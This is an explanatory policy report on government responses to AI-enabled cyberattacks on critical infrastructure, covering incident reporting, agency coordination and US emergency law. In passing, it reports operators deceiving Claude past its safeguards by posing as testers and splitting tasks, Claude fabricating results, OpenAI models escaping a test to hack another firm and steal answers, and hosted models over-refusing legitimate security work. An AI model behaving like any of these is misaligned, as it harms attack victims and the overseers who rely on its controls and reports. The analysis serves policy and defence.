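# How Governments Can Respond to Catastrophic AI-Enabled Harms Such as Large-Scale Cyberattacks

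## What is a catastrophic AI-enabled harm, and why would a government have to respond?

AI-enabled harm is damage that people cause with substantial help from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It is catastrophic when it endangers lives, the economy or the government's ability to function across a whole country. The main example is a large cyberattack on critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would have those effects, such as power, water, hospitals, banking and telecoms.

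Suppose five people with moderate technical skill use many copies of an AI model to attack the companies that run a country's electricity, card payments and hospitals. Over several weeks the software finds old flaws in office networks, collects passwords and works its way towards the systems that keep these services running. When the group acts one Monday morning, grid operators in two regions lose control of their substations, shops cannot take cards, and hospital staff cannot open patient records, so surgeons postpone operations and ambulances drive further. By noon each victim knows about its own failure but very little about the others. Nobody can yet say whether this is one attack, three attacks or a faulty software update.

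No publicly known attack has done all of this at once, but parts of it have happened. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, a June 2024 attack on a single supplier to the National Health Service forced the service to postpone 10,152 appointments and 1,710 elective procedures. An attack on electricity alone might also disrupt many other services. In *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, Matthews cites a 2018 warning from a US advisory council that a major grid failure could disrupt water, communications, transport, banking, fuel and healthcare.

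Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, told Axios for *The Big One* that a major attack would hit only a few targets or one industry, because it makes no sense to use the best weapons on everything. His reasoning depends on good attacks being scarce and expensive, and AI may make them less so.

### How an attack proceeds, and where AI helps

An attacker first scans the target for a vulnerability, a mistake in software or its set-up that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. The attacker then gets in with an exploit (code that takes advantage of the vulnerability) or a stolen password, and installs something that makes it possible to return later. Next, the attacker gathers more passwords, gains an administrator's rights and moves from machine to machine. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American contractor Booz Allen, divides the same sequence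 into seven stages.

The damage comes in the last stage of an attack, when the attacker may copy secrets, wipe disks, or encrypt files and demand money for the key (ransomware). To stop a turbine or a pump, the attacker usually has to cross from office computers into operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery.

AI speeds up the first three steps most clearly. One reason, according to David Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is that an exploit either works or it does not, and automated tools do well when success is that easy to recognise (Alexander Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A program can fail a thousand times with little consequence and keep trying. There is much less public evidence about the last step, because the best-documented case of an AI-run intrusion was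 espionage, not sabotage.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

The five people in the scenario are misusing AI because they want to cause damage and the system helps them, whereas in an accident nobody wants the damage. A run of failures in November 2026 hit Microsoft, American banks and the Federal Aviation Administration, and officials found no evidence that the wider series was coordinated or malicious. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, told Matthews that the week included both attacks and outages, and that security updates released too quickly for proper testing cause such outages.

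Loss of control is a different kind of harm, in which an AI system does damage against its operator's wishes. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to steal the test's answers (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*).

A real event may not fit neatly into one category. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, raised with Axios the possibility that a state that had already secretly gained access to food or water systems could lose control of an AI agent there and cause an outage it had not ordered. The cause would matter a great deal to whoever must decide which company to call or which country to blame, even if it made little difference on the first day to the people restoring the water supply.

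The kind of model also affects how much its developer can do to stop misuse. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. If the model is hosted, users reach it over the internet, and its developer can refuse requests, ban a customer or switch the service off. If it is open-weight, anyone can download its numerical parameters, and nobody can recall the copies.

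Attackers use both open-weight and hosted models. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC attributed the falling cost of AI-assisted attacks largely to ready-made hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other software use a hosted model, so an illegal reseller can supply people the developer would have turned away. Open-weight models also have defensive uses. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Kahn and Forlini that hosted models refuse much legitimate security work because analysing an attack looks a lot like preparing one.

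### How governments grade an attack

The United States grades cyber incidents on a six-level scale. The version below comes from the December 2024 draft of its National Cyber Incident Response Plan, as Matthews sets it out.

| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant incident |
| 1 | Green | Wider consequences unlikely |
| 2 | Yellow | Wider consequences possible |
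| 3 | Orange | Measurable impact expected on areas such as national security, public safety or the economy |
| 4 | Red | Severe incident with significant consequences expected |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives |

The levels depend on an incident's consequences, not the attacker's tools, so the use of AI does not by itself raise an incident's level. The opening scenario belongs at the black level. At nine in the morning, though, it might look like three unrelated incidents at yellow or orange, and the level would rise only when somebody connected them.

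Britain's NCSC counts three categories of incident as nationally significant: "national cyber emergency", which is the most severe, "highly significant incident" and "significant incident". According to POST, the NCSC placed 204 of 429 incidents in these categories in its 2025 annual review. That total does not show how many were among the most severe.

### The evidence for the threat

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected hackers using its coding tool to try to break into roughly 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of break-ins.

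The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from scouting to exploitation. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

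That estimate is based on the speed and pattern of requests, and no other organization has published a comparable count. Most of the attempts failed. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. But the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, which other groups can get just as easily. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them, which is possible only with hosted models.

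Models have done much better in tests since then. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Task length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Two later models exceeded both trends, but the test set has few of the longest tasks, and the institute does not treat the trend as a forecast.

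The AI Security Institute also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. A newer version finished it in six of ten attempts and also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around operational technology, in three of ten, which is some evidence about the damage step. Both networks were undefended, and the model started with access to them.

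The newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. Two OpenAI models still solved it in every completed run, the institute announced on 1 December 2026 (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

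The institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off and no security team watching the network. A set-up error also gave the models more internal access than intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the test range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems. The result is therefore strong evidence about how well the models can spread through a hardened network, but only weak evidence about whether they could beat an alert defender. The lack of safeguards would no longer make the tests unrealistic once an open-weight model reached the same level, because its users could remove its safeguards.

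The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had already publicly warned business leaders on 22 June 2026 that frontier models would transform cyber attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The statement is a call to action and gives the agencies' judgements, whereas the institute provides measurements. CyberScoop reported that the agencies also expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year despite companies' efforts to restrict them.

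In September 2026, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but Alexander Martin reported no comparable rise in real-world attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC was describing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, across several sectors. The agency also thinks it "highly likely" that criminals or states will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028 (Alexander Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

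Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that the head of the NCSC traced three-quarters of the past year's attacks on critical national infrastructure to hostile states. Small groups may become able to do what states do, as in the opening scenario, but so far states account for most of the known activity against these targets.

### The case that the danger is manageable

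Many security professionals think the alarm goes beyond what the evidence supports. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collects the views of several of them. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne rejected the inference that because AI can hack, it can hack everything and therefore control everything. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, pointed out that the most capable models need what are effectively supercomputers, so they could not copy themselves onto ordinary computers and keep running there.

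Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of taking over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the botnet would work, persist or escape the police.

These are good objections to the runaway AI scenario, but they mostly don't apply to misuse. Five people who rent a model to attack hospitals need neither a self-copying AI nor control of the internet. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates civilian cyber defence, told Johnson that companies can monitor AI agents, limit their permissions and detect odd behaviour, though this makes the agents somewhat slower and less capable. These measures work for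 hosted models and for agents inside a company that wants to control them, but an attacker running a downloaded model will not impose them.

The strongest objection to concerns about misuse comes from the NCSC itself. In November it said that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the AI hacking tools were noisy and therefore easy to spot, at least for now. Alexander Martin reports that the agency thinks AI mainly reduces the margin for error of organisations that neglect the basics. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies likewise say that getting the basics right matters more than having the most tools.

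How reassuring this is depends on how many organisations will do the basics in time. In 2024, 28% of the British public sector's computer systems were "risky legacy" technology, according to a figure POST cites, and old systems are hard to update. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Matthews that operators must choose between patching so fast that they may break essential systems and leaving those systems open to attack.

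The NCSC still expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own the networks and can change them, though it says they will have to invest to realise it. Chismon is more pessimistic about the near term, because a wrong defensive move can take down the system it should protect, so a person has to weigh each one, while an attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. Both views can be right if the dangerous period comes before automated defence matures. Even on the sceptics' account, then, a government has to plan for attacks that could have been prevented but were not.

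### What a government can do

Each company in the scenario can repair its own machines, but none can see the whole attack, decide which region gets scarce generators first, or order a supplier to act. Governments may take on a further duty if they restrict the open models that some defenders use. "Disarming people creates an obligation to defend them," Robert Trager of the University of Oxford told Kahn and Forlini.

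A government can do five things: find out what happened, coordinate, compel, pay and retaliate. To find out what happened, it relies on incident reporting and attribution. Incident reporting is a legal duty to tell the authorities about a serious event within a set time, and attribution is establishing who carried out an attack and with what tools. Both are hardest at the start. In 2022 guidance that Matthews summarises, CISA warned that the first two days could bring confusion, failed communications and lost forensic evidence. Coordination means deciding who leads and who helps whom, so that the police, technical agencies and operators do not work against one another.

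A government needs legal authority to compel anyone to act. A regulator can use a standing power at any time. An emergency power becomes available only after someone authorised to do so has declared a defined emergency or found that one exists. Either kind of power may allow a minister or agency to issue a direction, which is a binding order for a named organisation to do something or to stop.

A government can pay by giving relief to victims or by providing a public backstop, which is a promise made in advance to cover losses above what private insurers can bear. A financial rescue, or bailout, instead uses public money, guarantees or ownership to keep a company from failing, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

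Retaliation can mean sanctions, cyberattacks or military force. Nakasone told Axios that the United States would not necessarily limit its response to cyberspace. How to retaliate is mainly a question for foreign and defence policy. It matters to emergency response only where it affects what happens at home, for instance when the prospect of another attack changes which systems operators restore first.

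## How does a government find out, and who takes charge?

At noon on the Monday of the opening scenario, the grid operators, card companies and hospitals each know about their own failure. The government will recognise these failures as a single attack only if all these organisations report what happened and somebody compares the reports. Some companies report because the law requires it, and others because they want help. In the United States, companies that run critical infrastructure still have no general duty to report incidents to CISA.

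### Who must report, and how fast

Congress meant to change that in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Organisations covered by the act would have to tell CISA about a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. But the duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing it, and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. The White House was still reviewing it on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else.

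Other American regulators already set their own deadlines. Banks, for instance, have 36 hours to tell their federal regulator about a serious computer incident. Many comments on CISA's proposal asked for it to match such rules more closely. According to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into making the rule fit existing requirements. A closer match would save a bank from filling in two forms, but it would not ensure that the same official reads reports from both banks and hospitals.

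AI developers and software makers report under different laws again.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US, final rule not yet in force) | Critical infrastructure operators | Qualifying cyber incidents and ransom payments | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment |
| SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | Frontier model developers | "Critical safety incidents" | State Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if danger is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
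| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Large frontier model developers | Safety incidents | State authorities | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Serious incidents" | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (reporting since September 2026) | Makers of software and connected devices | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | National response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller report |

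CIRCIA gives victims three days to report an attack, which is a long time when software is running it. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace in the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, a model could get through four such networks, one after another, before the report was due. The three days also start only when the victim believes that something has happened, and the group in the scenario has already spent weeks inside its targets unnoticed. The Cyber Resilience Act may therefore be more useful on the first day. If the hospitals and the power companies run the same faulty product, its maker could be the first to hear from both.

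The laws for AI developers have a different weakness: most of them require a report only after harm has occurred. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that under SB 53 the theft of a model's weights (its numerical parameters) counts as an incident only once it has led to damage. The law's threshold for catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Nearly all of the EU act's categories of serious incident also require harm to have occurred, though the voluntary code asks signatories to report the theft of a model's weights within five days. SB 53 has one clear exception to the harm requirement, for a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

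SB 53 has another gap. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. In the opening scenario, the five people choose the targets and approve the main steps, so the developer could argue that it has no duty to report the attack, even if it causes a billion dollars in damage.

Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms. It sets thresholds a company can measure, such as whether an incident affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, or lasts more than 24 hours. DORA also makes firms add together incidents with the same root cause, so attackers cannot stay below the threshold by doing moderate damage in many places.

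### What the victim sees and what the developer sees

A hospital's security team may notice an administrator's account logging in at three in the morning, but it cannot tell whether a person or a model is using the account. The model's developer may notice that a customer who claims to be a security tester keeps asking for maps of networks, but it cannot know whether surgeons have lost their patient records. Anthropic was in the developer's position during the espionage campaign of September 2025.

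Gomez and colleagues call this detection asymmetry. The developer has nearly all of the early evidence and the least institutional incentive to report it, while the people who could judge the harm never see what triggered it. They see this as a reason to make reporting compulsory, since nobody can volunteer information whose importance they cannot assess.

Compulsory reporting would only partly close the gap, because developers' and victims' reports go to different offices. California's emergency office may pass a developer's report to the federal government, but somebody in Washington still has to match it with a report from a hospital. To improve victims' reports, CISA released a new form on 9 November 2026 that describes attackers' behaviour in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. Mascellino reports that the agency expects better data to help it link activity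 that would otherwise look like separate incidents, which is the problem at noon on Monday. If the attackers are running an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer sees the activity, so victims' reports matter even more.

### A proposal for 24-hour notice

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) suggests that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, supported by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable risk in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if it causes no harm.

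Suppose a developer has claimed that its model cannot meaningfully help a technically skilled person without security expertise to intercept communications at critical infrastructure. The developer then finds a user getting that kind of help from the model to target an electricity substation. The claim is now false, so the developer must report the event even if no one has lost power.

Ortega would require the developer to report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it. The first report could be short and cover what led to the incident, its effects and what the developer had done so far. A government agency would then coordinate containment, for example by bringing grid companies and other agencies together to restore power. The agency could later examine the model and the developer's records to find out why the safeguards failed, and order other developers to correct the same weakness.

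The deadline comes from other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity, and a laboratory has 24 hours to report that a genetically engineered organism has escaped containment. These rules apply even when nobody gets hurt. In 2024 a nuclear operator had to report that a secondary containment building had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested the reactor would melt down.

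However, developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency could address this by reviewing each case before release and insisting on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The proposal leaves open how it would apply to open-weight models, how hard a developer must look for misuse and how much evidence would weaken a claim.

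The proposal also dates from early 2025, when Ortega could still write that public models probably posed no threat to national security. After the test results of 2026, no developer could credibly claim that a frontier model can't help with a cyberattack. The case would have to rest on safeguards instead, and the developer would have to show that it refuses dangerous requests, detects users who get round the refusals, and bans them. Each time a user got round the refusals, one of these claims would weaken, and the agency might receive far more reports than it could act on in a day.

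### Which incidents need an international response?

The agency would need a way to sort those reports. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when to involve other countries. The criteria lead to one of three outcomes: "escalate" if an incident needs international coordination, "alert" if other countries should get information or support, and "discard" if it needs no international response.

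They tested the criteria on ten incidents, including the espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered, which reached "escalate" at the third criterion. The other answers in the table below come from applying the criteria to the facts that Anthropic published, to show what would have happened if the third had not led to escalation.

| Criterion | The espionage campaign |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Yes. By Anthropic's estimate, its model did most of the tactical work. |
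| 2. Do existing rules exclude this field, as some do for the military? | Possibly, where a country treats foreign espionage as a national security matter. |
| 3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control? | Gomez and colleagues escalate here. |
| 4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | Yes. One group used the same method on many targets, so the attempts form a cluster. |
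| 5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic? | Data theft from a handful of organisations, which is probably less than severe. |
| 6. Does containment need several countries? | Partly. There were targets in more than one country, but Anthropic could ban the accounts itself. |
| 7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Unknown. Nobody can take back stolen data. |
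| 8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere? | Yes. Other groups can get the same open-source tools and try the same deception. |

Without the third criterion, the campaign would probably have produced an alert. The summary of that criterion does not mention cyberattacks, so the campaign presumably meets it only if a model that users have tricked past its safeguards counts as one its developer no longer controls. One could fairly object that Anthropic had enough control to ban the users. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that assessors might answer such questions differently, and the answer to this one can change the classification.

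The first criterion is a bigger problem for the opening scenario. At noon on Monday nobody knows whether the attackers used AI, and a test that starts with this question can go no faster than the forensic work. The test does allow for different levels of confidence, so officials could proceed on a suspicion. But Gomez and colleagues left the attackers' intentions out of their criteria partly because responders can rarely determine them at this stage, and responders often can't identify the attackers' tools by then either.

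Requiring AI to have caused the harm can also exclude useful warnings. One of the ten cases concerned an allegation that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria exclude this case because the AI might have revealed the danger but did not cause the harm. They would also exclude a case in which a developer noticed someone planning a conventional attack on a power station.

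### Who leads in the United States

Once the reports begin to look like one attack, the government has to decide which agency does what. In the United States, Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016, divides the federal response to a significant cyber incident among three leads. The FBI investigates the attackers and tries to stop them. CISA, which took over the role from an earlier office in the Department of Homeland Security, helps victims find and repair the damage. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence brings together what the intelligence agencies know about the threat.

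The National Cyber Incident Response Plan sets out how this should work. The government published it in 2016, two years before CISA got its current name. A draft update followed in December 2024, and CISA took comments on it until 14 February 2025. Matthews was still describing the update as a draft after the outages of November 2026.

For a major incident, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Either the White House or two or more of the agencies involved can call for one. The group coordinates the work, but under the directive each agency keeps control of its own staff and equipment unless the agencies' heads agree otherwise.

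In the scenario, FBI agents reach a hospital on Monday afternoon and want to copy its disks before anyone touches them. CISA's engineers want the hospital to wipe and rebuild the same machines so that surgeons can operate. The intelligence agencies would rather leave the intruder alone for a few hours and watch where the stolen data goes. Each request is reasonable, but the hospital cannot satisfy them all at once. The coordination group is supposed to find a compromise, and if it fails, the dispute goes to the National Security Council and finally to the president. Other countries divide the work differently, as a later section describes.

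### Should CISA be able to give orders?

In *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, visiting fellow Andrew Faulhaber argues that CISA is the national coordinator but lacks clear power to direct other government bodies in a crisis. This gap in command would matter more if the attack also damaged the networks officials use to talk to one another.

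Faulhaber proposes that the government plan an operations centre for the coordination group, where CISA, the Department of Energy, the FBI, the military, the intelligence agencies and state and local governments could work together in person. Faulhaber also proposes a more authoritative lead agency, such as CISA.

CISA can already give some orders. On 27 October 2026, it gave federal agencies two days to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web depends on, because attackers were exploiting them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). But this power is for securing civilian agencies' own computers, so CISA cannot use it to send FBI agents to a different hospital or tell the Department of Energy which substation to help first.

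The power also does not extend to military or intelligence networks. When a reporter asked CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, on 17 November about an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA), he referred the question to the Defense Department (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*). So Faulhaber is right that CISA does not command the response.

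It is less clear that CISA should have authority over other agencies. The FBI's power to investigate comes from criminal law, and it answers to the attorney general. CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, so its director would be giving orders to staff in other departments, whose secretaries could still appeal to the president. CSIS refers to recent incidents where coordination and central leadership needed improvement, but it does not name them or identify a decision that came late because CISA lacked authority.

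A shortage of people could cause the same problems. In September 2026 CISA had hundreds of critical vacancies that it was about to fill, according to Geller (2026), *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*. It was also finishing the CIRCIA rule and setting up a new structure for coordinating with industry. Two months later it still had an acting director. New legal powers would do little for an agency without enough experienced staff to use them.

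The operations centre is the stronger half of the proposal because it needs no new power over other departments, and people in one room can keep working when email fails. Its weakness is that Faulhaber lists only public bodies as members, although private companies own most American infrastructure and, in an attack through a hosted model, the developer may have the best record of what the attackers did. The proposal would also expand the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's existing forum for working with industry and foreign partners, which could bring in some of these companies. A later section covers how such cooperation works.

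Giving one official narrow authority might be enough. The president could decide in advance that this official will settle specified disputes for the first two days, such as whether to copy a disk or restore a hospital ward's systems first, and leave all other powers unchanged.

### The outages of November 2026

All of this assumes that officials know they are dealing with an attack. During one week in November 2026, they had to find out whether a series of failures was one. On Wednesday 11 November, Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world. On Friday, a malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. The following Monday, payments slowed at JPMorgan Chase, and United Airlines had to delay departures because one of its own systems failed. On Tuesday, Apple and Marriott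 had problems, and the NSA lost an internal network that carries classified information.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports the explanations given for the outages. Microsoft cited a failure during a server upgrade and later traced it to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or deliberate.

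The NSA first said that the network had gone down during "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, then told Fox News that some systems had not come back up after engineers patched the PHP flaws. On 20 November, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the network seemed to be working again. AI had helped researchers find the PHP flaws, so it contributed to the outage even though nobody had attacked the NSA.

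Real intrusions also occurred at about this time. On 24 November an anonymous source told the Associated Press that attackers had breached an unclassified CIA system for analysing publicly available information, and it was not clear who was responsible. Matthews lists a security incident involving JPMorgan customers' data alongside the banking outages. According to Starks, Andersen's carefully worded assurance about the grounded flights was that CISA had found nothing to indicate malicious activity, which an investigator could also truthfully say on the first day of a real attack.

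Zack Whittaker, a journalist who has covered cybersecurity for more than a decade, writes that big outages are almost never cyberattacks (Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up*). If, for illustration, one major outage in 50 were an attack, an official who always blamed a fault would be right 98% of the time but would miss every attack. Outages may also become more frequent. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle with upgrading old systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws in them. Each failed update makes a real attack somewhat harder to recognise.

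After investigators establish that an outage was deliberate, they have to identify the attackers and their tools, and the evidence for each is in a different place. A victim's logs may show that somebody used a stolen password, but if an AI model chose that password, the proof may be in the developer's records or on the attacker's own computer. Identifying the attackers may take intelligence that neither the victim nor the developer has. Meanwhile, engineers may be erasing evidence as they restart and rebuild machines to restore the service.

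Much of the early response can start without these answers. A government can open the coordination group, find generators for hospitals and ask every operator to save its logs before knowing why the power failed. Similarly, the World Health Organization's rules require countries to report certain outbreaks whether they are natural or deliberate. Andersen made much the same argument on 17 November, saying that people care about outcomes such as clean water and full grocery shelves.

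The cause matters again once repairs begin. Removing a faulty update usually fixes the problem permanently, but an intruder who still has an administrator's password can come back. A hospital that restores its records without finding out how the attackers got in may lose them again the next day.

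## What can the United States order under its existing emergency and regulatory law?

Some repairs would require a company to put others ahead of its own customers. A grid operator may have to cut off customers so that a neighbouring region can keep its hospitals running, and a factory may have to send a transformer to a damaged substation instead of to the buyer who ordered it first. The government can ask companies to do this, but it needs a law to order them to. Elsea, Sykes and Lampe (2020), in *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act*, point out that the Constitution gives the president no general emergency power, so the president usually has to get it from Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills because no statute allowed it.

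Congress has since passed many emergency laws, most of them written for a particular kind of crisis. The table lists those most relevant to a cyberattack.

| Power | Trigger, and who decides | How long it lasts | Known use in a cyber event |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | President declares a national emergency | One year, renewable | Declaration on foreign hacking, in force since 2015 |
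| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President declares an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad | As long as the emergency | Sanctions on foreign hackers |
| Stafford Act | President, usually at a governor's request | No fixed limit | None known |
| Communications Act, section 706 | President proclaims an emergency (for radio) or a state or threat of war (for wires) | For wires, at most six months after the war or threat ends | None known |
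| Federal Power Act, section 215A | President finds a grid security emergency, then the energy secretary gives orders | 15 days, renewable | None known |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | President or a department finds an order necessary for national defense | Power expires on 11 December 2026 | None known as a response to an attack |
| "Significant incident" declaration | Homeland security secretary | 120 days, renewable | None known |
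| CISA emergency directive | CISA, over a threat to federal computers | Until CISA withdraws it | SolarWinds (2020) and others |
| Transportation security directive | Head of the Transportation Security Administration | 90 days, unless an oversight board ratifies it | Pipelines from 2021, then railways and aviation |
| Warrant for remote access | Judge, at the FBI's request | 14 days to carry it out | Several malware removals since 2021 |

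### National emergencies and foreign attackers

A declaration under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 makes powers in other statutes available, but it does not itself order anyone to do anything. The president has to name the powers the government will use. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, count 117 statutes that contain such powers. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution.

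Presidents have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 more than any of the others. When an "unusual and extraordinary threat" comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, the act lets the president investigate, block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest. In practice, the government freezes bank accounts and forbids Americans to do business with the people it names. For example, it could require an American cloud company to stop renting servers to a foreign hacker.

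President Obama declared an emergency over foreign hacking on 1 April 2015, and it now runs until April 2027. According to the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, it covers malicious cyber activity that people abroad carry out or direct. The Treasury could therefore freeze the assets of the five people in the scenario without a new declaration if they were working from abroad, but not if they were Americans working from Ohio. The act requires a foreign threat, and in June 2025 President Trump also limited sanctions under the 2015 emergency to foreign persons.

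The Treasury must also identify a target before it can impose sanctions. In January 2025 it used the cyber emergency to sanction a hacker in Shanghai whom it linked to a break-in on its own network, almost six weeks after it learned of the break-in. Sanctions can punish attackers and make it harder for them to spend a ransom, but they are too slow to help in the first week of a blackout.

### What the Supreme Court's tariff ruling changed

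In 2025 President Trump used the same act to put tariffs on imports from almost every country. Importers and a group of states sued, and on 20 February 2026 six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not allow tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute.

The majority's reasoning does not affect the usual cyber sanctions. The relevant clause contains nine verbs, including "block", "prohibit" and "direct and compel", and none of them involves raising revenue. The Court described the verbs as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". The president can therefore still order American companies to act, as long as the orders concern foreign property. But the ruling makes it riskier for a president to claim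 new powers under an old law, such as the power to run a domestic power company because a foreigner owns some of its shares.

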